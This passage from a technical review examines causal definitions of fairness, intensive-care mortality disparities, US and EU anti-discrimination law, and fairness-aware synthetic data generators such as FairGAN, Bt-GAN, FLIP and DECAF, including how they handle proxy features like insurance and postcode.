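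A weakness of conditional fairness is that it allows any route that passes through an admissible feature, whatever happened earlier on that route. For example, if a university unfairly rejected Black applicants, the effect reaches the employer through education and the résumé. Conditional fairness does not count that effect as bias if education has been declared admissible.

### Sceptical and benevolent presumptions

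Kilbertus and colleagues describe two opposite ways of treating a route that nobody has yet judged. On the sceptic's view, every route is suspect until someone justifies it. A prediction shows *unresolved discrimination* if any route from the protected attribute reaches it without passing through a "resolving variable", their term for an admissible feature. On the benevolent view, every route is acceptable unless it passes through a feature that someone has labelled a proxy. A prediction reached by a route through a proxy shows *potential proxy discrimination*. A feature that correlates strongly with ethnicity counts as a proxy in this sense only if someone has decided that it should not affect the prediction.

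The choice between the sceptical and benevolent views matters most for columns that nobody has labelled. Suppose a hospital table has 40 columns, and a committee has declared five admissible and three to be proxies. The sceptic forbids routes from ethnicity to the outcome through the other 32, while the benevolent analyst allows them.

Proxy discrimination proper, without the word "potential", depends on an imagined experiment. The notation do(P = p) means that the analyst sets the proxy to the value p for everybody, whatever would normally have determined it. A prediction R is free of proxy discrimination if

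Pr(R | do(P = p)) = Pr(R | do(P = p′)) for all values p and p′.

Kilbertus and colleagues work through a linear case. Ethnicity S affects both the proxy P and another feature X, and the proxy also affects X:

P = a·S + noise, X = b·S + c·P + noise, R = u·P + v·X.

Setting P to p for everybody and substituting gives

R = (u + v·c)·p + v·(b·S + noise).

This is independent of p only if u = −v·c, which gives R = v·(X − c·P). For example, if living in a deprived postcode lowers a credit score by 30 points, the lender adds 30 points back for applicants from those postcodes. The lender needs the postcode to make this correction, because deleting the column sets u to zero and leaves the postcode's influence in the credit score.

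The correction must use the causal effect of the postcode, not the difference in average score between deprived and other postcodes. Suppose that, as with Medicaid in the earlier example, 56 percent of people in deprived postcodes are Black, compared with 12 percent elsewhere, and that being Black also lowers the score by 20 points in other ways. The difference in average score is then 30 points from the postcode plus 20 × 0.44 from those other effects, or about 39 points, and a lender who added 39 instead of 30 would overcorrect.

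The sceptic has a harder task. Suppose an admissible feature E, such as education, replaces P. The sceptic accepts ethnicity's influence through E but has to remove the term b·S. If the predictor cannot use ethnicity, the only general solution is to ignore X, which also discards the accepted influence that reaches X through E. If the predictor can use ethnicity, it can subtract v·b·S and keep the rest. Removing only the unresolved discrimination may therefore require using ethnicity directly, which fairness through unawareness forbids.

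Pujol, Gilad and Machanavajjhala (2022), in *PreFair*, apply a sceptical rule called justifiable fairness, from earlier work, to synthetic data. It requires that for every set of features K that includes all the admissible ones, and every outcome o,

Pr(O = o | do(S = 0), do(K = k)) = Pr(O = o | do(S = 1), do(K = k)).

Because the rule covers every larger set K, two unfair routes that cancel each other out still break it. The lender's correction relies on such a cancellation and would fail, because two applicants with the same credit score would get different predictions if their ethnicity had led them to live in different postcodes. A graph satisfies justifiable fairness if every route from a protected attribute to the outcome passes through at least one admissible feature. PreFair's example from the Adult census data treats sex as protected, and education and marital status as admissible.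 An ordinary generator linked sex directly to income, whereas PreFair linked them only through education.

Pujol and colleagues allow for more than one outcome because a public dataset may serve several purposes. PreFair's faster algorithm lets an outcome be linked directly only to admissible features and other outcomes, so it treats any unlabelled column as inadmissible.

*Structure Selection for Fairness-Constrained Differentially Private Data Synthesis* (Ghahramanpour and Milani, 2026) enforces conditional fairness on the generated outcome. It lists postcode and neighbourhood as possible inadmissible features, along with a previous employer "in settings where it encodes segregation effects". The same column could therefore be acceptable in one city but not in another.

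### Why the data cannot settle the question

Medicaid patients in a hospital may be sicker because their insurance gave them poorer access to care, or they may have Medicaid because they became too ill to work. In the first case, insurance lies on the route from ethnicity to death. In the second, it is a consequence of illness, and changing it would not prevent deaths. Both explanations can produce the same correlations.

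Kilbertus and colleagues proved a general version of this. They reinterpreted two graphs that Hardt, Price and Srebro had published in *Equality of opportunity in supervised learning* (2016). Both graphs can generate the same joint distribution of ethnicity, outcome and features, and the best possible predictor is the same in both. When the same feature is declared admissible in each, that predictor shows unresolved discrimination in one graph and none in the other. No test that uses only the data, including demographic parity and every measure of leakage, can tell the two graphs apart.

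This result shows what can happen in the worst case. The example depends on a coincidence in the numbers, and if an analyst rules out such coincidences, the pattern of independence in a dataset narrows down the possible graphs. But Kilbertus and colleagues argue that the coincidences arise naturally when people design predictors. In a hospital, the analyst also has to account for causes that nobody recorded, and so needs to know how the data came about in any case.

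### Routes to death in intensive care

*An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (Plečko, Secombe and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to deaths in intensive care, using data on 38,844 patients from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III from the same Boston hospital, and 1,035,890 patients from 181 Australian hospitals. In Boston, the death rate was 0.8 percentage points higher for White than for Black patients. In Australia, it was 0.4 percentage points higher for Indigenous than for non-Indigenous patients.

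They split each gap into three parts. The confounded part comes from age and sex, and in Australia also from socioeconomic status. The indirect part passes through chronic illness, the diagnosis at admission and the severity of illness. Whatever remains counts as direct. Measured as majority minus minority, the parts were

Boston: 0.8 = 1.1 (confounded) − 1.3 (indirect) + 1.0 (direct),

Australia: −0.4 = 1.8 (confounded) − 2.7 (indirect) + 0.5 (direct).

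The two countries have opposite overall survival gaps, but the same effects appear in both. Minority patients were younger, by 6.3 years on average in Boston and 13.6 in Australia, which improved their chances of survival, while worse health and more urgent admissions reduced them. With everything else equal, minority patients were slightly more likely to survive.

The total disparity left unexcused depends heavily on what the admissible list includes. A positive figure means that the majority dies more often.

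| Features accepted as legitimate | Boston | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| None (demographic parity) | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| Age and sex, plus socioeconomic status in Australia | −0.3 | −2.2 |
| These and chronic illness, diagnosis and severity | +1.0 | +0.5 |

If no features are admissible, a generator for the Boston data would have to lower the death rate of White patients or raise that of Black patients. If age and sex are admissible, Black patients are at a disadvantage, and if illness is also admissible, White patients are again at a disadvantage. These results depend on the researchers' causal graph, which others might draw differently. The researchers treat socioeconomic status as a confounder, merely associated with ethnicity. But if past discrimination made Indigenous Australians poorer, socioeconomic status lies on a route from ethnicity to death, and treating it as admissible excuses that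 discrimination. A later paper, *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (Plečko, 2026), gives postcode as an example of a confounder, whereas Ghahramanpour and Milani, like Golob and colleagues, treat it as a forbidden step between ethnicity and the outcome.

**Existing illness** has the strongest case for being admissible. It affects survival physically, the hospital did not cause it, and comparing death rates without accounting for it reveals little about the quality of care. But Black patients in Boston had more chronic illness at the same age, and Plečko and colleagues suspect that poorer access to primary care explains much of this. Records may also be incomplete for people who seldom see a doctor, so two patients with the same recorded illnesses may not be equally ill.

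**Admission through the emergency department** is harder to judge. Emergency patients are at greater risk whatever their ethnicity, and a hospital cannot avoid knowing how a patient arrived. But in both countries minority patients were more likely to have unplanned admissions, even after adjustment for age. Indigenous Australians were 182 percent more likely than others to enter intensive care for a medical reason and 14 percent less likely to enter after planned surgery.

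Plečko and colleagues think that this also explains why minority patients survived slightly better when everything else was equal. If better primary care keeps milder cases in the majority group out of intensive care, the minority patients there will include more people with a good chance of survival. They rejected a biological explanation because the advantage appeared in two unrelated populations and only among medical admissions. If they are right, poor care outside the hospital shows up in the records as a lower death rate inside it. A generator that removed the direct route would then erase evidence of unequal care while appearing to correct an advantage.

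Insurance type is the hardest route to defend as legitimate. It has no physical effect on the body, it reflects income and employment, and if it affects the treatment a patient receives, that is the kind of unequal care an audit is meant to detect. The argument for accepting it is that it stands in for unrecorded illness and poverty, which do affect survival, and that a model without it may underestimate the risk of poorer patients. This justifies measuring illness and poverty better, or using insurance cautiously in prediction, but it does not make insurance a legitimate reason for differences in survival.

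The answer therefore depends on whose conduct is being audited. For an audit of a hospital's own care, it seems reasonable to accept age and illness on arrival as explanations for differences in outcome, to exclude insurance, and to report results both with and without emergency admission as an accepted explanation. For an audit of the whole health system, illness and emergency admission are part of what needs explaining. Both audits should exclude anything that happened after the patient arrived, such as treatments or how often nurses took measurements, because unequal care may have caused it. Severity scores calculated from the first day in intensive care are a borderline case.

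### How much the admissible list can vary

Golob and colleagues tested generators on two datasets, using three lists for each. Adult contains census data on income, and COMPAS contains records of American criminal defendants, with reoffending within two years as the outcome.

| Dataset and list | Protected | Admissible |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, from PreFair | sex, race, native country | type of employer, education, occupation, weekly hours, capital gains, capital losses |
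| Adult, broad | sex | type of employer, education (as category and as number), occupation, weekly hours |
| Adult, narrow | sex, race | education (as number), weekly hours |
| COMPAS, from PreFair | sex, race | degree of the charge, number of prior offences |
| COMPAS, broad | race | the same two, juvenile felonies, juvenile misdemeanours |
| COMPAS, narrow | sex, race, age group | degree of the charge |

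Under the broad Adult list, an income gap between ethnic groups is not a violation, because race is not protected. A gap that arises because Black workers have different occupations is a violation under the narrow list but not under PreFair's. In COMPAS, the lists differ on whether prior offences are admissible. Prior offences are relevant to reoffending but also reflect how heavily the police patrol a neighbourhood, and only the narrow list excludes them. Marital status, which is admissible in PreFair's own illustration, appears on none of the Adult lists.

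The lists differ in their protected attributes as well as their admissible ones, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of either. In the Adult graph that Golob and colleagues drew by hand, they had to cut an average of 0.75 arrows over the lists for unawareness, 4 for conditional fairness and 8.75 for demographic parity. In COMPAS the averages were 1.33, 1.67 and 3.33, in the same order. They expected a short list of admissible attributes to make conditional fairness behave more like demographic parity, which follows from the definitions. But they averaged their results over the three lists, so the published figures do not show how much the gap in a downstream model's predictions depends on the choice of list.

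### American law

Courts applying American disparate-impact law face a question much like whether a feature is admissible. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on general tests. These requirements excluded Black applicants far more often than White ones, and the company had not shown that they were related to job performance. The Supreme Court held them unlawful, whatever the company's intention. Education, the textbook example of an admissible feature, was therefore not admissible in that case.

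In 1991, Congress wrote the rule into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the federal law on employment discrimination. A plaintiff must identify a practice that causes a disparate impact. The employer can defend the practice as "job related" and "consistent with business necessity", but the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt. A neutral feature that merely correlates with ethnicity can therefore be lawful if the employer justifies it, but courts treat using a feature *because* it correlates with ethnicity as intentional discrimination.

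For hospitals, the main laws are Title VI of the same Act, which covers anyone who receives federal money, and the anti-discrimination section of the Affordable Care Act. Federal agencies long applied disparate-impact rules under Title VI, but in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) the Supreme Court held that private individuals cannot sue to enforce those rules, so enforcement depends on the agencies.

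Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on 23 April 2025, therefore matters to hospitals. The order makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and directs agencies to give low priority to enforcing such liability. It also revokes presidential approval of parts of the Justice Department's Title VI regulations and instructs the Attorney General to begin repealing or amending such provisions across the government. The department removed them from its own regulations in December 2025. Other agencies have separate rules, so a hospital should check the current rules of the Department of Health and Human Services.

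The order could not repeal a statute, so Title VII still contains the 1991 provision and private plaintiffs can still sue under it. Several states also have their own disparate-impact laws, and intentional discrimination remains unlawful everywhere.

Correcting a disparity can also be unlawful. The city of New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam, the one Feldman and colleagues analysed, because White candidates did much better than Black candidates. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was racial discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable. The case concerned promotions, not synthetic data, but a developer whose method changes individual outcomes according to ethnicity should take legal advice before using it to make decisions about people.

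### European law

The European Union's Racial Equality Directive of 2000, which covers health care as well as employment, distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of racial or ethnic origin, and the Directive allows almost no justification for it. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. Such a practice is lawful if it has a legitimate aim and the means of achieving it are appropriate and necessary. Fairness through unawareness resembles the ban on direct discrimination, and conditional fairness resembles the rule on indirect discrimination, with the justification corresponding to the admissible feature.

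The legal categories of direct and indirect discrimination correspond only loosely to the causal routes, because using a proxy can fall under either category. In the *CHEZ* case (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company set meter heights by district, mounting them six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The EU's Court of Justice held that this would be direct discrimination if the company did it for reasons relating to ethnic origin, and otherwise could be indirect discrimination. The reason for using a postcode can therefore matter as much as its correlation with ethnicity.

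Testing for either kind requires data on ethnicity, a special category under the General Data Protection Regulation that organisations may process only on limited grounds. In 2022, in a case about spouses' names that could reveal sexual orientation, the Court of Justice held that this protection extends to data that reveal sensitive information indirectly. A strong proxy for ethnicity may therefore need the same protection as an ethnicity column.

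The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, created an exception for processing special categories of data to find and correct bias. The original 2024 version limited this exception to providers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, with effect from 27 July 2026 according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The new Article 4a, as given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, lets providers of high-risk systems process such data "exceptionally", and only where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the exception now also covers providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The conditions include strict security, technical limits on reuse, and deletion once the bias has been corrected.

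The developer may use real ethnicity data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not achieve the purpose. A developer who has a good synthetic table with an ethnicity column may therefore find it hard to justify using real ethnicity data. But synthetic records alone cannot establish how a model treats real patients, so the developer has a strong reason to keep real ethnicity data for the final test. A developer who deleted the data after that test could not repeat it after the patients or the model had changed.

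The amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The Act is expected to take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The Racial Equality Directive and the data-protection rules apply in the meantime.

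## Generators that penalise dependence on ethnicity

To keep associations they consider biased out of the synthetic data, designers can add a penalty to the generator's training that grows as its data depend more on ethnicity. The effect on a proxy depends on which columns the penalty covers. Some designers penalise only the gap in the outcome between ethnic groups, while others penalise every trace of ethnicity in a row, including the proxies.

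### How a generative adversarial network learns

In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one quantity drives the training of both the generator G, which turns random noise z into rows, and the second network, the discriminator D, which outputs the probability D(x) that a row x is real:

V(G, D) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where the first average runs over real rows and the second over generated ones. Updates to the discriminator raise V by moving its output towards 1 for real rows and towards 0 for generated rows. Updates to the generator lower V by changing its rows so that the discriminator's output for them rises. If the discriminator is always the best possible one, lowering V amounts to lowering the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between the real and the generated data, a measure of difference that is zero only when two distributions are identical. A perfectly trained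 GAN would therefore copy the link between ethnicity and death along with every other link in the table.

### Penalising the gap in outcomes

The simplest addition is a parity penalty. Tiwald and colleagues took an existing generator for tables and trained it on a weighted sum of two losses:

L = L_accuracy + w · |Pr(Y = 1 | S = 1) − Pr(Y = 1 | S = 0)|.

The first loss measures how well the synthetic data match the real distributions, and the second is proportional to the parity gap. Raising the weight w trades accuracy for fairness. The procedure ran 50 times on the Adult census data, with sex as the protected attribute. In the real data, about 10 percent of women and 30 percent of men had high incomes, a ratio of 0.33. In the synthetic data the figures were 22 and 25 percent, a ratio of 0.88, which passes the 80 percent rule. The overall shares of men and of high earners did not change,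 and the other pairwise correlations changed little.

With two protected attributes, separate penalties for sex and race can miss a gap that affects only one combination, such as Black women. Tiwald and colleagues therefore balanced the four combined groups. Some difference remained, which they say a heavier weight on the penalty would reduce.

The parity penalty targets only the dependence between ethnicity and the outcome, while the accuracy loss penalises other departures from the real data. If the accuracy loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which maximum likelihood fitting minimises, the closest dataset that satisfies parity keeps the same distribution of patients within each combination of ethnicity and outcome and changes only the sizes of the combinations.

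In the hospital example, 11.8 percent of all patients die, so the generator lowers the death rate of Black patients from 15 to 11.8 percent and raises that of White patients from 11 to 11.8 percent. Two-thirds of the Black patients who died had Medicaid, in both the real and the synthetic data. The share with Medicaid hardly changes, going from 50 to 49.4 percent of Black patients and from 10 to 10.1 percent of White patients. The difference in death rates between patients with and without Medicaid falls from 10 points to 8.0. A downstream model that uses only insurance would predict a gap of 3.2 points between real Black and White patients if trained on the synthetic data, compared with 4 points if trained on the real data.

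If the downstream model also uses ethnicity, the gap falls to less than 0.1 points, because the model learns a lower risk for Black patients than for White patients with the same insurance. Tiwald and colleagues predicted income from every other column, including sex, so their results do not show what would happen if the downstream model left sex out. The calculation also explains why the penalty handles an artificial proxy so well. Once parity holds, a column with no link of its own to the outcome loses all its association with the outcome, whereas insurance keeps most of its association.

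### A second discriminator for the protected attribute

Xu and Zhang (2018), in *FairGAN*, went further and penalised dependence on the protected attribute in the whole row. Their generator receives a value of the protected attribute, drawn at its real frequency, and produces the features and the outcome to go with it. One discriminator, D₁, distinguishes real rows from generated ones. The other, D₂, looks only at generated rows, without the protected attribute, and predicts which group each row belongs to. The combined objective is

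V = V₁(G, D₁) + λ · V₂(G, D₂),

where λ sets the weight of fairness. With the best possible discriminators, the generator minimises

JSD(real rows, generated rows) + λ · JSD(generated rows of group 1, generated rows of group 0).

Xu and Zhang point out that both terms cannot be zero when the real groups differ, so the generator settles on a compromise.

This penalty weakens ethnicity's links to the outcome and to every proxy at once. In the hospital example, with λ = 1, the compromise is a dataset in which about 20 percent of Black patients and 15 percent of White patients have Medicaid, instead of 50 and 10 percent. The difference shrinks from 40 points to about 5. Most of the change falls on Black patients, the smaller group, because altering their rows increases the first term less.

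Xu and Zhang built a variant in which D₁ never sees the protected attribute. The two terms then no longer conflict, because the generator can reproduce the real mixture of rows and attach the protected attribute at random. This makes any dataset look fair without changing what a downstream model learns from it. Anyone who reuses this design should check that the generator isn't assigning the attribute at random.

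Categorical columns need special treatment because the generator learns from small adjustments passed back through the discriminator, and a category such as Medicaid cannot change by a small amount. Xu and Zhang solved this by first training an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses a row into a list of numbers and the other, the decoder, rebuilds the row from them. Their generator produces the numbers, and the decoder turns them into a row. Because the decoder had learned from biased data, they continued to adjust it while training for fairness.

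FairGAN was trained on the Adult data, again with sex as the protected attribute, for 2,000 rounds without the fairness term and 2,000 more with it. A linear classifier predicted sex from the other columns with a balanced error of 15 percent on the real data and 39 percent on the FairGAN data, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A stronger classifier might have predicted sex more accurately. FairGAN weakened the proxies without removing them, but models trained on its data still showed a smaller gap between the sexes.

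### Instability and data quality

Adversarial training is unstable because the networks keep changing in response to each other. If the discriminator becomes too good, its output barely changes when the generator's rows change slightly, so the generator has nothing to learn from. The generator may also collapse onto a few kinds of row that happen to score well. A second discriminator, D₂, makes training less stable because the generator's updates alternate between two conflicting aims, matching the real data and making the groups identical. A collapsed generator also fully meets D₂'s objective, because ethnicity can't be inferred if all the generated patients look alike.

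The published figures are consistent with this. Over five FairGAN datasets, the difference between the sexes in the share of high earners averaged 4.1 points, down from 19.9, but with a standard deviation of 3.0. Ramachandranpillai and colleagues compared FairGAN on MIMIC-III with HealthGAN, a generator of medical data that has no fairness term. On alpha-precision, which measures how realistic the synthetic rows are, FairGAN scored 0.56, with a spread of 0.53, and HealthGAN scored 0.82. On beta-recall, which measures how much of the variety in the real rows the synthetic rows cover, FairGAN scored 0.21 and HealthGAN scored 0.52. Ramachandranpillai and colleagues developed a rival method and may have tuned FairGAN less carefully than their own, but low recall is what a collapsing generator would produce.

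### Penalising mutual information

Bt-GAN, Ramachandranpillai and colleagues' generator for hospital data, replaces the second discriminator with an estimate of mutual information and works in three stages.

The first stage trains the generator on the real data without any fairness term. Hospital tables often lack the outcome for some patients, so Bt-GAN builds on Triple GAN, which adds a classifier that supplies the missing labels. The discriminator evaluates pairs of features and label from both the generator and the classifier. During this stage, Bt-GAN also records a score for how well the synthetic data represent each subgroup. The score is the logarithm of the odds of membership in the synthetic data divided by the odds in the real data. If 8 percent of real patients but only 5 percent of synthetic patients are Black, the score is log(0.0526/0.0870) = −0.50. Ramachandranpillai and colleagues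 regard a group as adequately represented if its score is between log 0.9 and −log 0.9, or about ±0.11.

The second stage fine-tunes the generator with the loss

L_F = L_GCD + α · L_MI.

L_GCD is the Triple GAN loss from the first stage, and L_MI is the mutual information between ethnicity S and the generated row W, as estimated by the small network described earlier.

Each round trains the estimator until its estimate is as high as possible, then adjusts the generator to lower that estimate. Bt-GAN also samples its training rows according to the scores from the first stage, so that the generator trains on more patients from underrepresented groups. The published formula gives these groups negative scores, so implementers have to convert the scores into positive weights that are larger for these groups.

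This sampling produces too many rows of some kinds, which the third stage corrects by rejection sampling. The output D of the first-stage discriminator gives the ratio of real to synthetic density as D/(1 − D). A generated row with D = 0.5 has a ratio of 1, and a row with D = 0.2 has a ratio of 0.25, so Bt-GAN keeps the second kind a quarter as often. This step could reintroduce bias, because a perfect version of it would restore the real distribution of every column that the discriminator sees, including any bias among those columns. Ramachandranpillai and colleagues found no sign of this in their leakage tests on the mortality labels.

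The full Bt-GAN scored 0.81 on alpha-precision, roughly the same as HealthGAN, and 0.61 on beta-recall, higher than HealthGAN. Without the sampling steps, it scored 0.70 and 0.54. Much of its advantage in quality over FairGAN may therefore come from the sampling steps rather than from how each model penalises ethnicity.

### What zero mutual information would require

Ramachandranpillai and colleagues state the aim of the second stage as I(W; S) = 0, where W is the pair of generated features and generated label and S is ethnicity. The mutual information between ethnicity and a whole row is at least as large as that between ethnicity and any one column, so if this condition held, the outcome, insurance, postcode and every other proxy would all be independent of ethnicity.

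However, the artificial proxy described earlier kept its full correlation with ethnicity, so the mutual information for the whole row was far from zero. Perhaps the penalty's weight was too low, or the small estimator missed some of the dependence. In practice, Bt-GAN treated the proxy much as a parity penalty would.

They chose the weight by comparing how well a model predicted mortality at different values of α. At α = 1 the penalty was strong but accuracy fell severely, and at α = 0 there was no penalty. They settled on 0.5 as a compromise but did not measure how much dependence remained. A designer who wants to remove the proxies should also plot an ethnicity classifier's score against α.

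As written, L_GCD compares only features and labels with the real data, so a generator could meet the condition without increasing L_GCD by assigning ethnicity at random, as in Xu and Zhang's variant. The drop in accuracy at α = 1 suggests that the generator changed the features instead.

Bt-GAN's penalty is also closer to FairGAN's than it appears, because the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two equally large groups is exactly the mutual information between group and row. FairGAN trains its second discriminator on equal numbers from each group, whereas mutual information depends on the groups' real sizes. In the hospital example, having Medicaid carries 0.15 bits of information about ethnicity if the groups are equal in size, but only 0.06 bits if there are 8 Black patients for every 71 White ones, as in the Bt-GAN cohort. The same value of α therefore penalises the same proxy less when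 the minority is smaller. Drawing equal numbers from each group for the estimator would avoid this.

The table shows what each penalty would do to the hospital data if training worked perfectly. The last column gives the gap in predicted deaths among real patients for a downstream model that uses only insurance.

| Data | Medicaid, Black / White | Deaths, Black / White | Difference in death rate, Medicaid vs. others | Gap among real patients |
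|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 50% / 10% | 15% / 11% | 10 points | 4 points |
| Parity penalty, gap fully closed | 49% / 10% | 11.8% / 11.8% | 8.0 points | 3.2 points |
| Second discriminator, λ = 1 | 20% / 15% | 12.0% / 11.5% | 10 points | 4 points |
| Mutual information of zero | 18% / 18% | 11.8% / 11.8% | 10 points | 4 points |

The two penalties on the whole row remove most or all of the association between ethnicity and insurance, but this downstream model still learns that patients with Medicaid die twice as often, as in the earlier example where insurance was unrelated to ethnicity. FairGAN's published gaps are smaller than this calculation suggests, perhaps because its generator also changed how the features relate to income. But its objective does not require that change, so users cannot rely on it happening with other data.

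### Later parity methods

Later designs keep the parity idea but replace the adversarial parts. In *Privacy-Preserving Fair Synthetic Tabular Data*, Sarmin, Rahman and colleagues (2025) use one generator and one discriminator, and add penalties for the parity gap and for privacy to the generator's loss. The privacy penalty grows with the share of real records that are closer to a synthetic record than to any other real record. They train with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to move to become the other and gives the generator a usable signal more reliably than the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Their model had the best parity among four generators on three of four datasets. The fairness penalty concerns only the outcome, so its effect on a proxy should be the same as under the method of Tiwald and colleagues.

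Diffusion models have also largely displaced GANs. A diffusion model adds noise to real rows step by step until only noise is left, while a network learns to reverse each step. The trained network can then turn fresh noise into new rows. *Balanced Mixed-Type Tabular Data Synthesis with Diffusion Models* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trains such a network to produce a row for any requested outcome and protected attributes. The method requests outcomes at their real frequency and every value of each protected attribute equally often, regardless of the outcome, rather than using a fairness penalty. To limit distortion, it ignores the protected attribute's influence on a value when that influence differs too much from the outcome's.

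If the network learned perfectly, this would give the same dataset as an ideal parity penalty, except with groups of equal size. The link between ethnicity and insurance would remain, and a model that uses only insurance would keep 2.9 of the 4 points. On the Adult, COMPAS and Bank Marketing datasets, Yang and colleagues divided the lower group's rate of positive predictions by the higher group's. This ratio rose from an average of 0.46 for models trained on real data to 0.68, while the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.85. The protected attribute was sex for Adult and COMPAS and age for Bank Marketing, so these tests did not directly measure fairness by ethnicity.

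The generated data was still of lower quality than data from TabSyn, a diffusion model without a fairness mechanism. The average error in single-column distributions was 11.9 percent, compared with 1.5 percent for TabSyn, and the error in correlations between pairs of columns was 18.3 percent, compared with 4.1 percent. The same tests included TabFairGAN, a 2022 GAN that trains for accuracy first and adds its fairness loss in a second phase. It raised the ratio on Adult from 0.31 to 0.55 but lowered it on COMPAS from 0.68 to 0.45, so a penalty that works on one dataset can fail on another.

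In *FairDiffuseVQVAE*, Nagesh, Bagheri and Rahmani (2026) first penalised differences between the groups in the model's internal representation, along with correlations in its output. They dropped this approach after finding that quality suffered while fairness hardly improved. Their final model instead generates equal numbers from both groups. This does not by itself achieve demographic parity, although they say it does so by construction. If a generator produces 500 Black and 500 White patients but copies each group faithfully, 15 percent of the Black patients and 11 percent of the White patients still die.

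They report a parity ratio of 0.70 and call this 47 percent better than Yang and colleagues' model, but Yang and colleagues reported 0.68 for that model on the same three datasets. The new model also lost about 15 points of AUC, and poor prediction alone may make the gaps smaller.

### Later whole-row methods

Hyrup, Panagiotou and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy*, return to the aim of removing the protected attribute from the whole row. They argue that people who publish synthetic data rarely know what others will use it to predict, and that a dataset made fair for predicting loan approval is not guaranteed to be fair for predicting income. Their generator, FLIP, therefore treats every column as a possible outcome and aims to make all of them independent of the protected attribute.

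FLIP avoids both an adversary and an estimator network. Its measure comes from the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion,

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²,

where K and L record how similar each pair of the n rows is on two different sets of variables, and H subtracts the averages. The criterion is large when rows that are alike on one set are also alike on the other. A program can calculate it directly from a batch of data, so no second network has to keep up with the generator. FLIP uses a normalised version to compare the patterns of activity that the two groups produce inside the network.

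Training has two phases, as in Bt-GAN. The first aims only at quality, apart from balancing the groups. The second minimises

L_fair = (distance from the first-phase representation) + λ · (difference between the groups' patterns).

The first term stops the network from scrambling everything to achieve fairness. FLIP compares only how features vary together within each group, so two groups can match on this measure and still differ in other ways, such as their averages.

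On the Adult data, the gains in fairness levelled off at λ = 4, and higher values mainly reduced quality. The next table gives the average change from the real data over four census datasets, with sex as the protected attribute and without strong privacy protection. Cluster balance measures how evenly the sexes are spread over natural clusters in the data, using the sex that a classifier infers from the other columns.

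| Generator | Error in guessing sex | Cluster balance | AUC for the usual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLIP, λ = 4 | +67% | +27% | −10% |
| PreFair | +26% | +19% | −13% |
| TabularARGN | +14% | +7% | −6% |
| TabFairGAN | +7% | −9% | −5% |

TabularARGN, a later generator by Tiwald and others, enforces fairness only when it generates the outcome. It did well on the usual outcome but, like TabFairGAN, had little effect on the other columns, as expected of a method that leaves proxies unchanged. With TabFairGAN, the error in guessing sex rose while the cluster balance fell. Hyrup and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the apparent improvement came from assigning sex almost at random, the same loophole as in Xu and Zhang's variant. FLDGM, an earlier generator by Ramachandranpillai and others, showed the same pattern more strongly, and Hyrup and colleagues could not reproduce its published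 results.

*Fairness-Optimized Synthetic EHR Generation for Arbitrary Downstream Predictive Tasks* (Tarek and Poulain, 2024) also aims to serve many tasks, but it adds synthetic health records to the real ones instead of replacing them. The proxies in the real records therefore remain in the training data, and any improvement has to come from training on the added records.

Making the whole row independent of the protected attribute also produces impossible records. Hyrup and colleagues give the example of male wives, which appear because sex must become unrelated to the "wife" category. In a hospital table, sickle-cell disease would have to be as common among White patients as among Black patients. Such a table would mislead anyone studying the disease, and it conflicts with the judgement that existing illness is a legitimate reason for groups to differ.

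A designer who treats illness as an admissible feature could instead penalise the conditional mutual information I(Y; S | R), which is zero exactly when the synthetic data satisfy conditional fairness with the admissible features R. Ramachandranpillai and colleagues mention conditional mutual information as a way to extend Bt-GAN to equalised odds, which requires the same error rates in every group, but they did not test this extension.

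## Generators that cut causal links, change outcomes or rebalance groups

A designer who uses a fairness penalty must choose it before training and retrain the generator if the list of admissible features changes. Other designs keep fairness out of the training loss and instead cut selected links between columns, redraw the outcome or change the number of records in each group. These methods affect proxies very differently.

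### Cutting links in a causal graph

DECAF, the generator of van Breugel and colleagues, needs a causal graph of the table. It has a small neural network for each column. Each network receives only the column's parents, meaning the columns with arrows pointing into it, along with random noise Z:

X_j = G_j(parents of X_j, Z_j).

The networks fill in each row in the order of the arrows. In the hospital example, the first network draws a patient's ethnicity, the next draws insurance given ethnicity, and the last draws death given insurance. As in any GAN, a single discriminator compares the complete generated rows with real ones. At this stage, the generated data still reproduce the bias in the real data.

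The designer makes the cuts later, when drawing the synthetic rows. To cut the arrow from insurance to death, the generator gives the death network a substitute value x̃ in place of the patient's insurance:

death = G(insurance = x̃, Z).

The generator draws the substitute independently and keeps the patient's own insurance in the finished row. If 18 percent of the substitutes are "Medicaid", matching the real share, every patient's risk of death is 0.18 × 20 + 0.82 × 10 = 11.8 percent. Half of the Black patients and a tenth of the White patients still have Medicaid, so insurance predicts ethnicity as well as it did before. But it no longer predicts death, so a downstream model gains nothing from using it. Because the links are cut after training, one trained generator can produce a separate dataset for each definition of fairness or each outcome.

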